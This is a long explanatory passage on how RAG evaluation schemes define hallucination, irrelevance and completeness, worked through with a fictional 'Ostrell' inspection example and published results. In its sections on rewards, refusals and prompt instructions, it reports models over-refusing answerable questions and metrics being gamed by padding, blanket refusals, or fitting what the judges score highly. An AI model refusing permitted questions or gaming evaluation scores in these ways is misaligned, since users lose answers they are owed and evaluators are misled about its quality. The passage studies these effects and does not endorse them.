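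Ragas measures answer relevance by having a language model write questions that the answer could address, three by default according to *Answer Relevance*, a page of the library's documentation. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of these questions and that of the user's question, so it rises as the vectors point more closely in the same direction. It does not depend on whether the answer is true. If the answer digresses into company history, some of the generated questions may be about that history, which lowers the score.

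Es and colleagues intend this score to penalize both incomplete answers and redundant material, so a low score doesn't show which problem an answer has. The score may also miss an omission. A model given the Ostrell answer could easily write "What did safety inspectors find at Ostrell's factories in 2025, and what happened next?", which is nearly the employee's own question. Nothing in the answer suggests that a finding about Corley is missing. When Es and colleagues tested the measure, they obtained the less relevant answers by telling ChatGPT to answer incompletely, so they didn't test whether it penalizes redundant material.

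Context relevance measures the search results, not the answer. If each of the four retrieved passages has five sentences, and one sentence in each is needed, context relevance is four out of twenty, or 20%, whatever the system writes.

### Adding the reference answer

*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits both the system's answer and the reference answer into claims, then checks each set against the other answer and against the retrieved passages. Precision is the share of the system's claims that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the system's answer. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the five key points are the claims in the reference answer, the Ostrell answer has a precision of 37.5%, a recall of 60% and an F1 score of 46.2%.

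Ragas has since added a similar measure. In an example from Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's location and height, while the response gives only its location. The response scores 1.0 for precision and 0.67 for F1.

In RAGChecker, each claim in the answer falls into one of four groups, shown here with the Ostrell claims:

| | In the retrieved passages | Not in the retrieved passages |
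|---|---|---|
| In the reference answer | Correct and supported: C1, C2, C3 (37.5%) | Self-knowledge: none (0%) |
| Not in the reference answer | Noise sensitivity: C7, C8 (25%) | Hallucination: C4, C5, C6 (37.5%) |

The top row gives precision, and the left column gives faithfulness. Self-knowledge covers correct claims that the model made without evidence, such as a lucky guess that the fine was £40,000. Ragas would count that guess as unsupported, but RAGChecker would not count it as a hallucination.

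Ru and colleagues further divide noise sensitivity by whether the claim came from a relevant or irrelevant passage. A passage is relevant if it contains at least one claim from the reference answer. C7 and C8 come from a relevant passage, because the annual report also says that inspectors visited all three factories.

RAGChecker calls every claim in the bottom row "incorrect", which is misleading because the founding date is true and the annual report supports it. A useful detail, such as the month of the Ashby inspection, would also count as incorrect if the reference answer didn't include it. Noise sensitivity therefore doesn't measure falsehood, and it measures off-topic content only roughly.

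Ru and colleagues tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. The system with the highest F1 score combined GPT-4 with the search model E5-Mistral. Its precision was 62.0%, so 38% of its claims were missing from the reference answers. The retrieved passages contained most of those missing claims, so only 5.7% of all its claims were hallucinations. Treating every claim outside the reference answer as a hallucination would have made the rate look nearly seven times as high.

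The definition also affects comparisons between models. With the same search, Mixtral-8x7B had a hallucination rate of 4.0%, lower than GPT-4's, but its precision was only 53.1%. It made fewer claims without a source but repeated more passage material that was not in the reference answers.

RAGChecker also helps to find the cause of omissions. It measures the share of reference claims that the search found, called claim recall, and the share of those found that the answer then stated, called context utilization. In the Ostrell case, the search found evidence for four of the five key points and the answer stated three of those four. When a model states nothing correct without evidence, the two shares multiply to give completeness:

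80% × 75% = 60%.

For GPT-4 with E5-Mistral, average claim recall was 83.5% and average context utilization was 60.4%. So the search missed about 17% of the reference claims, and the model left out roughly another 33% that the search had found. Improving the search alone would have left most of the gap. These two shares are approximate because the published figures are averages.

Unlike RAGEval's labels, RAGChecker's recall doesn't separate contradictions from omissions. Its checker tests only whether the answer supports a reference claim, so the false fine at Brill and the missing shutdown at Corley both count as missing.

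Splitting both texts can also make the matching harder. Suppose an answer says in separate sentences that inspectors visited Ashby, Brill and Corley in 2025. No single claim establishes K1, that they visited all three factories, but together the claims do. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) therefore counts a reference fact as covered if one claim or any combination of claims establishes it. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims, the method first selects claims similar to the fact in wording or meaning, then has a language model look for the smallest sufficient set. RAGChecker avoids this problem by comparing each reference claim with the whole answer.

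### Completeness without a list of required facts

A completeness score needs some standard of what the answer should have contained. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, take theirs from the retrieved passages. RAGBench is a collection of about 100,000 examples from 12 question-answering datasets. GPT-4 marked which sentences in the retrieved passages were relevant to the question and which ones the answer used. Friel and colleagues call their four measures TRACe, after letters in the names utilization, relevance, adherence and completeness:

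- Relevance = (number of relevant retrieved sentences) / (number of retrieved sentences)
- Utilization = (number of retrieved sentences that the answer uses) / (number of retrieved sentences)
- Completeness = (number of retrieved sentences that are both relevant and used) / (number of relevant retrieved sentences)
- Adherence = yes if the retrieved passages support every part of the answer, otherwise no

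Completeness needs its own formula because relevance and utilization can both be high while the answer uses the wrong sentences. If five of ten retrieved sentences are relevant and the answer uses five of the ten, relevance and utilization are both 50%. But if only one of the five sentences it uses is relevant, completeness is 20%.

In the Ostrell case, with four passages of five sentences each, four of the twenty sentences are relevant, so relevance is again 20%. The answer uses those four sentences and the two about company history, so utilization is 30%. Completeness is 100%, although the answer omits the shutdown at Corley. This assumes that GPT-4 counts the sentence about the fine as used, even though the answer misreported the amount. If it didn't, completeness would be 75%.

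A worse search can score just as well on TRACe completeness. Suppose the search had returned only the Ashby inspection report and the penalty notice, and the system had correctly written that Ashby passed and that the regulator fined Ostrell £40,000 over the exits at Brill. The answer would have used everything relevant in the retrieved text, so its completeness would be 100% by TRACe but 40% by key points. In general, if the search finds half the evidence and the model uses all of it, completeness is 100% by TRACe but 50% against the full list.

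This score is useful for judging the language model separately from the search. But it doesn't measure how much of the full answer is missing, and neither do TRACe's other scores. Its relevance score measures how much unneeded text the search returned but doesn't account for needed text the search missed.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) also takes its standard from retrieved documents, but the evaluator retrieves them. It searches for evidence on the question, extracts facts from that evidence and checks how many of them the answer covers. If this search found the Corley inspection report, the omission would lower the score. The completeness score therefore depends on how good the evaluator's search is.

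*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) bases completeness on the question. A language model divides the question into aspects, and the score is the share of them that the answer explicitly addresses. The employee asked which factories inspectors visited, what they found and what happened as a result. The Ostrell answer addresses all three, so it could score 100%. RAGVUE measures the search by applying the same aspects to the retrieved passages, which could also score 100% without the Corley report. Aspects can reveal that an answer left out part of a question, but they help much less when the number of facts needed for one part depends on the documents.

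### Contradictions, whole answers and off-topic claims

Ragas and RAGChecker treat contradicted and unsupported claims alike. *MRAG-Suite* (2025), a benchmark for RAG systems that search images and text, labels them separately but counts only unsupported claims as hallucinations. By that definition, C5 and C6 give the Ostrell answer a hallucination rate of 25%. The false fine lowers faithfulness but doesn't count as a hallucination, even though the penalty notice contradicts it.

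RAGVUE is stricter. It counts a claim as hallucinated if any part lacks support, and it requires names, places and dates to match the source exactly. *TriQua*, by contrast, gives partial credit. C4 would fail under both Ragas and RAGVUE, but a more lenient judge might pass a long claim with one wrong date.

Hallucination rates also depend on whether the evaluator counts claims or whole answers. TRACe's adherence metric judges each answer as a whole, so one unsupported claim has the same effect as ten. In Ru and colleagues' test, GPT-4 with E5-Mistral made 12 claims per answer, and 5.7% of the claims were hallucinations. If the hallucinations were spread at random, about half of the answers would contain at least one. They probably cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but the rate per answer could still be several times the rate per claim.

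Scoring individual statements instead of whole responses can reverse a comparison between models. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* reports that when experts scored whole responses, adding retrieved passages lowered factuality by 6.0% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for Llama-3.1. When they scored individual statements, the declines were 1.6% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Llama-3.1.

None of the measures so far simply counts off-topic claims. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, come closest with a score for the LiveRAG Challenge, a contest in which teams answered 500 questions from a collection of 15 million web documents. An automatic judge labeled each claim in an answer Direct, Useful or Useless with respect to the question. The relatedness score is:

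Relatedness = (number of Direct claims) / (number of Direct claims + number of Useless claims).

If C1 to C4 are Direct, C5 and C6 Useful, and C7 and C8 Useless, the Ostrell answer's relatedness is four out of six, or 67%, because Useful claims are left out of the fraction. If the judge instead labeled C5 and C6 Direct, because they describe what happened after the inspection, relatedness would be six out of eight, or 75%, which matches the plain count of two off-topic claims in eight.

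LiveRAG's version of completeness, called coverage, scores a reference claim 1 if the answer states it, 0 if omitted and −1 if contradicted. If all five Ostrell key points are Direct, coverage is (3 − 1)/5, or 40%, which equals RAGEval's completeness minus its key-point hallucination. An answer that stated two key points and contradicted none would also score 40%, so coverage alone doesn't show whether an answer made a false statement or only left information out.

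The contest's faithfulness formula uses the same three values but takes the highest one across the retrieved passages. C4 would therefore score 0 rather than −1, because three of the four passages don't mention the fine. Two teams averaged below −0.9, which under this formula would require almost every claim to contradict every passage. The contest's software probably gave some unsupported claims lower scores than the published formula would.

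### The rival definitions compared

The table below gives each scheme's nearest equivalent to the three scores, with results for the original Ostrell answer where the definition allows a count. Completeness ranges from 40% to 100% across the schemes, even though the answer and the documents are the same.

| Scheme | Hallucination | Irrelevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEval, by Zhu and colleagues | Key points that the answer contradicts, out of all key points: 20% | Key points that the answer neither states nor contradicts, out of all key points: 20% | Key points that the answer states correctly, out of all key points: 60% |
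| Ragas, by Es and colleagues | Answer claims that the retrieved passages do not support, out of all answer claims: 37.5% | Similarity between the user's question and questions generated from the answer | No separate score in the original version |
| RAGChecker, by Ru and colleagues | Answer claims in neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages, out of all answer claims: 37.5% | Answer claims in the retrieved passages but not in the reference answer, out of all answer claims: 25% | Reference claims that the answer states, out of all reference claims: 60% |
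| TRACe, by Friel and colleagues | Whether any part of the answer lacks support in the retrieved passages: yes | Retrieved sentences that do not help with the question, out of all retrieved sentences: 80% | Relevant retrieved sentences that the answer uses, out of all relevant retrieved sentences: 100% |
| LiveRAG, by Carmel and colleagues | No separate score; unsupported and contradicted claims lower faithfulness | Useless answer claims, out of Direct and Useless claims: 33% | Reference claims stated minus those contradicted, out of all reference claims if all are Direct: 40% |
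| RAGVUE, by Murugaraj and colleagues | Answer claims that the retrieved passages do not fully support, out of all answer claims: 37.5% | A judge's rating of how well the answer fits the question | Aspects of the question that the answer addresses, out of all aspects: 100% |

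## When does reducing hallucination cost completeness?

The easiest way for a system to make fewer false statements is to leave out low-confidence statements. Some of these would have been true, so the answer becomes less complete. But hallucination can also fall because the system finds better evidence or reads it more accurately, and then completeness tends to rise.

### A confidence-threshold model

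Suppose a question has ten key points, and the system has drafted a statement for each and estimated the chance that the statement is right. The estimates are 95% for four statements, 80% for three and 50% for the other three. They are calibrated, so statements given an 80% chance are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that a wrong statement always contradicts its key point. The system includes every statement whose estimate reaches a chosen threshold and omits the rest.

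With a threshold of 90%, it states four facts. On average 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 of them are right and 0.2 are wrong, and the other six key points go unmentioned. Lower thresholds give these expected scores:

| Threshold | Facts stated | Completeness | Key-point hallucination | Key-point irrelevance | Claim hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 38% | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 7 | 62% | 8% | 30% | 11% |
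| 50% | 10 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 23% |

With n key points, stating a fact that has a chance p of being right adds p/n to expected completeness and (1 − p)/n to expected key-point hallucination. Lowering the confidence threshold for stating a fact therefore raises both scores, and each further reduction adds more hallucination relative to completeness. Lowering it from 90% to 70% adds 24 points of completeness and 6 points of hallucination, while lowering it from 70% to 50% adds 15 points of each. The best threshold depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one, which evaluators can express as a penalty for wrong answers.

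Now suppose a better search raises the chance of being correct from 50% to 95% for each of the three most doubtful facts. Stating all ten facts then gives 90.5% completeness and 9.5% hallucination, so both scores improve. With the threshold at 90%, however, hallucination rises from 2% to 3.5%, because the system states seven facts instead of four. A better system can therefore hallucinate slightly more than a worse one. When both systems state seven facts, the improvement shows in both scores, with completeness rising from 62% to 66.5% and hallucination falling from 8% to 3.5%.

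A threshold helps only if the estimates separate right statements from wrong ones. A system that omitted six of the original ten facts at random would score about 31% for completeness and 9% for hallucination, instead of 38% and 2%. On average, 23% of the statements it kept would still be wrong.

### Thresholds on real answers

In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model gives each claim in its draft a confidence score and discards the claims that score below a threshold. It then writes the final answer from the remaining claims, with the score printed beside each one.

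Conformal filtering chooses the threshold from examples. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, had a language model search Wikipedia up to three times for each question, write an answer and split it into claims. For each retrieved passage, they multiplied its similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and used the highest product as the claim's score. They took 30 questions with claims already labeled as supported or unsupported and recorded the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each answer. From these scores they set a threshold intended to leave a target share of new answers, such as 90%, with no unsupported claims.

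OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced these results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article:

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Share of kept claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 87.7% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 92.6% | 88.6% |
| 90% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 97.1% |

Out of every 100 claims in the unfiltered answers, about 88 were supported and 12 were not. The strictest filter kept about 24, nearly all of them supported, so it discarded roughly 65 supported claims to remove 12 unsupported ones. The direction was the same for both models and all three question sets that Rehman and Yeh tested, but each set had only 60 questions, and each model checked the support for its own claims. The number of claims kept is also only a proxy for completeness, since some of the discarded claims may not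 have been needed.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found a worse trade-off with a much less informative score. For an ordinary RAG system using Llama 3.1 8B, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of claims kept from 67.4% to 11.1%, and the supported share of those claims fell from 90.3% to 86.7%. The share of non-empty answers with no unsupported claims still rose from 76.6% to 88.5%, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an unsupported one. Looking only at whole answers would therefore give the false impression that the filter was picking out the reliable claims.

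Models can sometimes judge their own uncertainty much better than this. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen3-8B was right on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, it was right on only 10.94%, so each extra correct answer came with about eight wrong ones. *Sufficient Context* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a separate rating of whether the retrieved passages contain enough information, and uses both to decide whether the model should answer. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered than confidence alone.

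A system can also keep a doubtful fact but state it less precisely. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) investigates this approach. "The regulator fined Ostrell over the exits at Brill" is true whenever K4 is true, so it is at least as likely to be right as a statement that includes the amount. The employee would learn about the fine without getting a false figure. But RAGEval's labels allow no partial credit, so a judge would probably count K4 as omitted.

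### Training for grounding or for coverage

Developers can also make a model more cautious through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score leaves out a quality such as completeness, training does not reward the model for preserving it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained copies of the same model with different scores, or rewards, to see how grounding and coverage would change. Two language models listed the required and optional key points for each question, and a third merged the lists. The rewards use three quantities:

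- G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- C measures coverage. While any required point is missing, C = 0.8 × (required points covered) / (required points). Once the answer covers them all, C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered) / (optional points), or just 0.8 if there are no optional points.
- P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

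The main rewards were G alone, C alone, an even mixture (0.5G + 0.5C), and a mixture with a small preference term (0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P).

Suppose all five Ostrell key points are required. The one-line reply that Ashby passed and the reply stating K1, K2 and K3 both have G = 1, but their C scores are 0.16 and 0.48. Rewarding G alone gives both replies full marks, while the even mixture gives them 0.58 and 0.74. But an answer that stated all five points and added one unsupported sentence would get only 0.40 from the even mixture, less than the one-line reply. Even a soft mixture can therefore favor an incomplete answer over a complete one with an unsupported sentence.

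The results below are averages over four tests and two automatic judges. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and coverage is the average value of C.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounding | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: grounding | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
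| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| Even mixture | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 0.457 |
| Mixture with preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.382 | 0.461 |

Two of the DeepSeek rows don't match the paper's results for individual tests. The individual results average 0.496 and 0.223 for the grounding-only reward, which suggests that the summary swapped this row with another. They average 0.451 and 0.436 for the mixture with preference. With either set of figures, the grounding-only reward raised grounding and lowered coverage, and the mixture improved both.

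Rewarding only one score raised that score and lowered the other in each model. Coverage-only training increased the number of factual sentences in Qwen's answers from 16 to 36 and cut the share of fully grounded answers by more than half. Training on a mixture of the two rewards improved both scores over the untrained models, so those models could still gain on one score without losing on the other. The trained versions of Qwen still showed a trade-off, because no mixture came close to the grounding score of 0.412 reached with the grounding-only reward. For DeepSeek, the even mixture achieved almost the same grounding as the grounding-only reward with at least twice the coverage. Much of DeepSeek's coverage loss under the grounding-only reward was therefore avoidable.

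About 70% of the fall in Qwen's average coverage under the grounding-only reward came from a test in which the model wrote biographies from memory. Coverage on that test fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage, so rewarding grounding can't be the specific cause. The results on FACTS Grounding, the test closest to RAG, are better evidence for the trade-off than the overall averages. That test supplies a document with each question. On it, the grounding-only reward raised Qwen's grounding from 0.44 to 0.81 and cut its coverage from 0.60 to 0.43, while the mixture with preference reached 0.58 for grounding and 0.75 for coverage.

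The automatic judges are another weakness. For biographies written from a supplied Wikipedia article, the grounding-only reward lowered Qwen's coverage from 0.824 to 0.684 by Gemini Flash's scores, but raised it from 0.360 to 0.527 by GPT-OSS's. The researchers also used the same judging prompt for training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to write what these judges score highly. Both trained models are small, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues caution that larger ones may respond differently.

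Their group had found a similar effect in an earlier experiment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded long answers mainly for having no unsupported claims. On FACTS Grounding, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that met this standard rose from 47.1% to 82.4%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct implies that supported claims fell from about 7.1 per answer to 4.2, and unsupported ones from about 1.4 to 0.3. The answers therefore lost nearly three supported claims for each unsupported claim removed. When the researchers also rewarded the number of claims, the answers became longer but less accurate.

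The same training had a different effect on short questions. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B declined more often but still gave more correct answers, which rose from 33.7% to 41.2% while wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. Its training data had included other TriviaQA questions. On SimpleQA, which covers more obscure facts, correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7% and wrong ones from 70.6% to 5.0%. There the model mostly learned to decline, and it lost few correct answers because it had given so few before training.

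*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives another example of a model becoming more cautious with little loss of accuracy. The training reward scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions on one factual test, yet its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

### When the evidence changes

A threshold only selects among statements that the model has already drafted. Filtering can remove hallucinations but can't make an answer more useful, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* Changing the evidence, by contrast, changes which facts the model can state and how likely it is to get them right. When Chen and colleagues gave models a reference text sufficient to answer each question, a larger share of answers contained enough correct information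 than when the models were given only the question. This held for every size of Qwen3 model and every question set they compared. Zhu and colleagues likewise saw all three key-point scores improve when they passed more passages to the model.

Poor evidence can worsen both the completeness and hallucination scores. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 medical questions with and without retrieval. Half of the questions came from patients, and half resembled those in the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations covering the retrieved passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

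Retrieval lowered factuality and completeness for both GPT-4o and Llama. The share of answers containing every required statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for each model. Completeness counted by individual statement fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama. If the models had become more cautious, factuality would have risen as completeness fell.

The likely reason is the poor quality of the passages. Of the 16 passages retrieved for each question, 22% were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The passages supported 33% of the required statements. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant. GPT-4o correctly judged a hormone level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal with retrieval because a passage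 about a different context gave 25 as the upper limit.

Retrieval did help when it worked. The researchers compared the coverage of the same required statements with and without retrieval, grouped by what had happened to the evidence:

| Evidence for the required statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
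| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Llama covered about half of the statements in the last row without retrieval, but fewer when given 16 passages that did not support them. The irrelevant text seems to have made it omit statements it could otherwise produce from memory.

The experts agreed less about factuality than about relevance or completeness, so the finding that factuality fell is less certain than the finding that the passages were mostly irrelevant. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.926 for matching citations to passages, 0.757 for the relevance of passages, 0.742 for completeness and 0.512 for factuality (95% confidence interval 0.372 to 0.636). Each expert rated all four answers to a question, so a strict or lenient rater would have affected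 the answers with and without retrieval alike. But the smallest differences amount to very few answers. A drop of 2.5 points is five answers out of 200, and GPT-4o's six-point drop in fully factual answers is 12.

Better retrieval reversed the decline in some follow-up tests. The researchers trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer as a new search query. On the multiple-choice test MedQA, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 passages from the ordinary search and 76.2% with 16 from the improved search. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90%, gained nothing on that test. These accuracy scores don't measure hallucination and completeness separately.

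The kind of irrelevant passage also affects accuracy. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, kept the number of distracting documents at five but made them harder to tell from the right one. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 80.8% on Chinese questions and from 89.0% to 84.7% on English ones. Nothing in the prompt made the model more or less willing to answer.

Comparing the completeness and hallucination scores of two versions of a system is often enough to tell a change in caution from a change in evidence or ability. If completeness rises and hallucination falls, the new version is better on both. If both rise or both fall, the system may only have moved its threshold, and the evaluator would need to run each version at several thresholds to find out whether one is better overall.

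### Refusals and padding

Some changes, such as padding, improve one score without making the answer more useful. Padding lowered the Ostrell answer's claim hallucination and left its key-point scores unchanged. This works only when the evaluator measures the share of claims that are unsupported. If the answer must contain no unsupported claims to pass, padding doesn't help, and each added sentence could introduce one.

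A model that refuses an answerable question scores zero on both completeness and key-point hallucination. It also does well on whole-answer scores, because an answer with no claims has no unsupported ones. In Rehman and Yeh's strictest test on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the filter left 83% of GPT-6 Luna's answers empty. Under the usual convention, which treats empty answers as fully supported, about 98% of all answers then counted as fully supported. But the share of questions that received a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 65% to about 15%. Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiment similarly counted refusals as correct long answers, and their trained Qwen model refused about 30% of biography requests on one test.

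Commercial RAG systems vary greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three of them on 1,000 short factual questions. When they answered, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time, but one declined 0.2% of the questions and another declined more than 10%. The system that declined more was not noticeably more accurate on the questions it did answer. It isn't necessarily worse, though, because a system that almost never declines may be answering from its training when the documents lack the answer. A company that wants answers only from its own files would not accept that.

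Models also refuse questions they should answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on passages with deliberately introduced flaws. Even leading models handled refusal correctly less than half of the time on tasks with several documents; some answered too readily and others were too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found large differences between models in how often they declined questions that the supplied text did answer. Refusing an answerable question lowers completeness, and it reduces hallucination only if the model would have got the answer wrong.

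Better search can make refusals more accurate. In a test reported in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets, so that the system ought to refuse. With a search that also used embeddings, the system refused 76.7% of the time and gave unsupported wrong answers 12.8% of the time. With a search method that let the model require particular words, refusals rose to 82.8% and unsupported wrong answers fell to 8.3%. The researchers argue that repeated failures of a precise search clearly indicate that the evidence is missing, while a looser search keeps returning related passages that encourage the model to answer.

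### Instructions not to make things up

Many developers add a line to the prompt telling the model to say when it can't find the answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured the drawbacks of such a line in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026). They inserted invented facts into a long text made from Balzac's novels and gave each model 30 questions at a time. Some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some asked about things the text never mentioned. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that followed from the text. The stricter version added an instruction to reply that the information was not mentioned if the text neither stated nor implied it, and ended with "Don't make it up."

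These are the shares of correct responses with the standard prompt and with the added instruction:

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Absent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

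The instruction made only ChatGPT-5-mini's answers much less complete. With the longest text the model could accept, its score on absent information rose from 73% to 90%, but its score on stated facts fell from 89% to 72% and on inferences from 88% to 68%. It had started to reply "not mentioned" about facts that were in the text. Deepseek became better at recognizing absent information and lost almost nothing, while Gemini and Claude barely changed. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss a "safety tax", but their results suggest that its size depends on the model and the length of the prompt. They put the whole text in the prompt and retrieved nothing, so the figures may not apply to a RAG system that passes only a few short passages.

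Other tests also found that a model can decline more often with little loss on the questions it should answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tried a system prompt describing situations in which a model should not answer. The prompt increased abstention without much reducing the number of answers to questions the model should answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) combined an instruction with a method for ending the model's reasoning early. For a DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. Neither experiment was designed around retrieved documents.

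A model may still need to be told to say "I don't know" after it has been trained to do so. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

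Because of this sensitivity, a comparison of RAG systems depends partly on the evaluator's prompt. Tan and colleagues object to the standard instruction to refuse when the documents lack the answer, because models better at following instructions will tend to refuse more. A model could then score low on completeness because it followed the instruction, rather than because it was unable to use the documents.

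The user's wording can affect abstention as much as the developer's. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), gpt-oss abstained 41.3 percentage points more often on neutral evidence when the user insisted on a claim and asked the model to confirm it. A confident earlier statement attributed to the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the wording. Part of the rise for gpt-oss may come from the scoring, which counted a reply as an abstention if the model said it could not confirm the claim.

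## What happens to the scores as the number of documents grows?

The number of documents affects the scores mainly by changing which evidence reaches the model. Adding passages to the prompt usually brings in some new evidence and some irrelevant text. A larger collection makes the right passages harder to find, unless the added documents also help answer the question. When the required facts are spread across many documents, the search has more chances to miss one.

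### More passages in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues gave Llama3-8B two, five and then eight passages of 512 tokens for each DragonBall question. On the English questions, all three scores improved with each increase:

| Passages (k) | Retrieval recall | Completeness | Key-point hallucination | Key-point irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.16% | 51.29% | 22.29% | 26.42% |
| 5 | 55.10% | 63.96% | 16.80% | 19.24% |
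| 8 | 64.05% | 69.41% | 13.96% | 16.63% |

Completeness rose by 18 points when the number of passages increased from two to eight. The share of key points that answers contradicted fell by about 8 points and the share they omitted fell by about 10, so missing evidence had been causing false statements as well as omissions.

Completeness rose by nearly 13 points when the number of passages increased from two to five, but by only about 5 when it increased from five to eight. On the Chinese questions, it rose from 55.04% to 70.38% and then to 72.32%. Retrieval explains much of this slowdown, because recall on the Chinese questions rose by 24 points in the first step and by 6 in the second.

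Eight passages total at most 4,096 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about prompts with 50 or 100 passages. Zhu and colleagues warn that hallucination could rise again if the search returned mostly irrelevant text. The medical study, in which only 22% of the 16 passages were relevant, may be such a case.

Adding documents to a prompt usually also makes it longer. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of documents. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a test set that supplies 20 Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. Two to four paragraphs contain the necessary facts, and the others cover related subjects. The researchers cut the 20 paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally just the necessary ones. Each time, they kept the prompt the same length by extending the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same Wikipedia pages.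 They also kept the necessary facts in similar positions.

Adding documents lowered most models' scores, by up to 20%, even though every prompt contained all the evidence. Only Qwen2's scores stayed steady. The other models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, also date from 2024, so the size of the loss may differ for current models. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of related ones, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. The losses therefore probably come from text that resembles the evidence rather than from the number of documents.

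The experiment can't show whether the models omitted more or made more false statements. Its score, also called F1, measures the word overlap between a short answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "Missouri", "Kansas" and "I don't know" both score zero.

The two experiments are compatible because Zhu and colleagues' extra passages brought new evidence, which Levy and colleagues' extra documents lacked. The Ostrell answer shows how the two effects combine. Its completeness is the share of facts that the search found times the share of those facts that the answer stated, or 80% × 75% = 60%. If k rises from 4 to 10 and the search now returns the Corley report, the model has evidence for every fact, and completeness improves as long as the answer states more than 60% of them. If the six extra passages don't include the Corley report, completeness falls when the answer states less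 than 75% of the facts that the search found.

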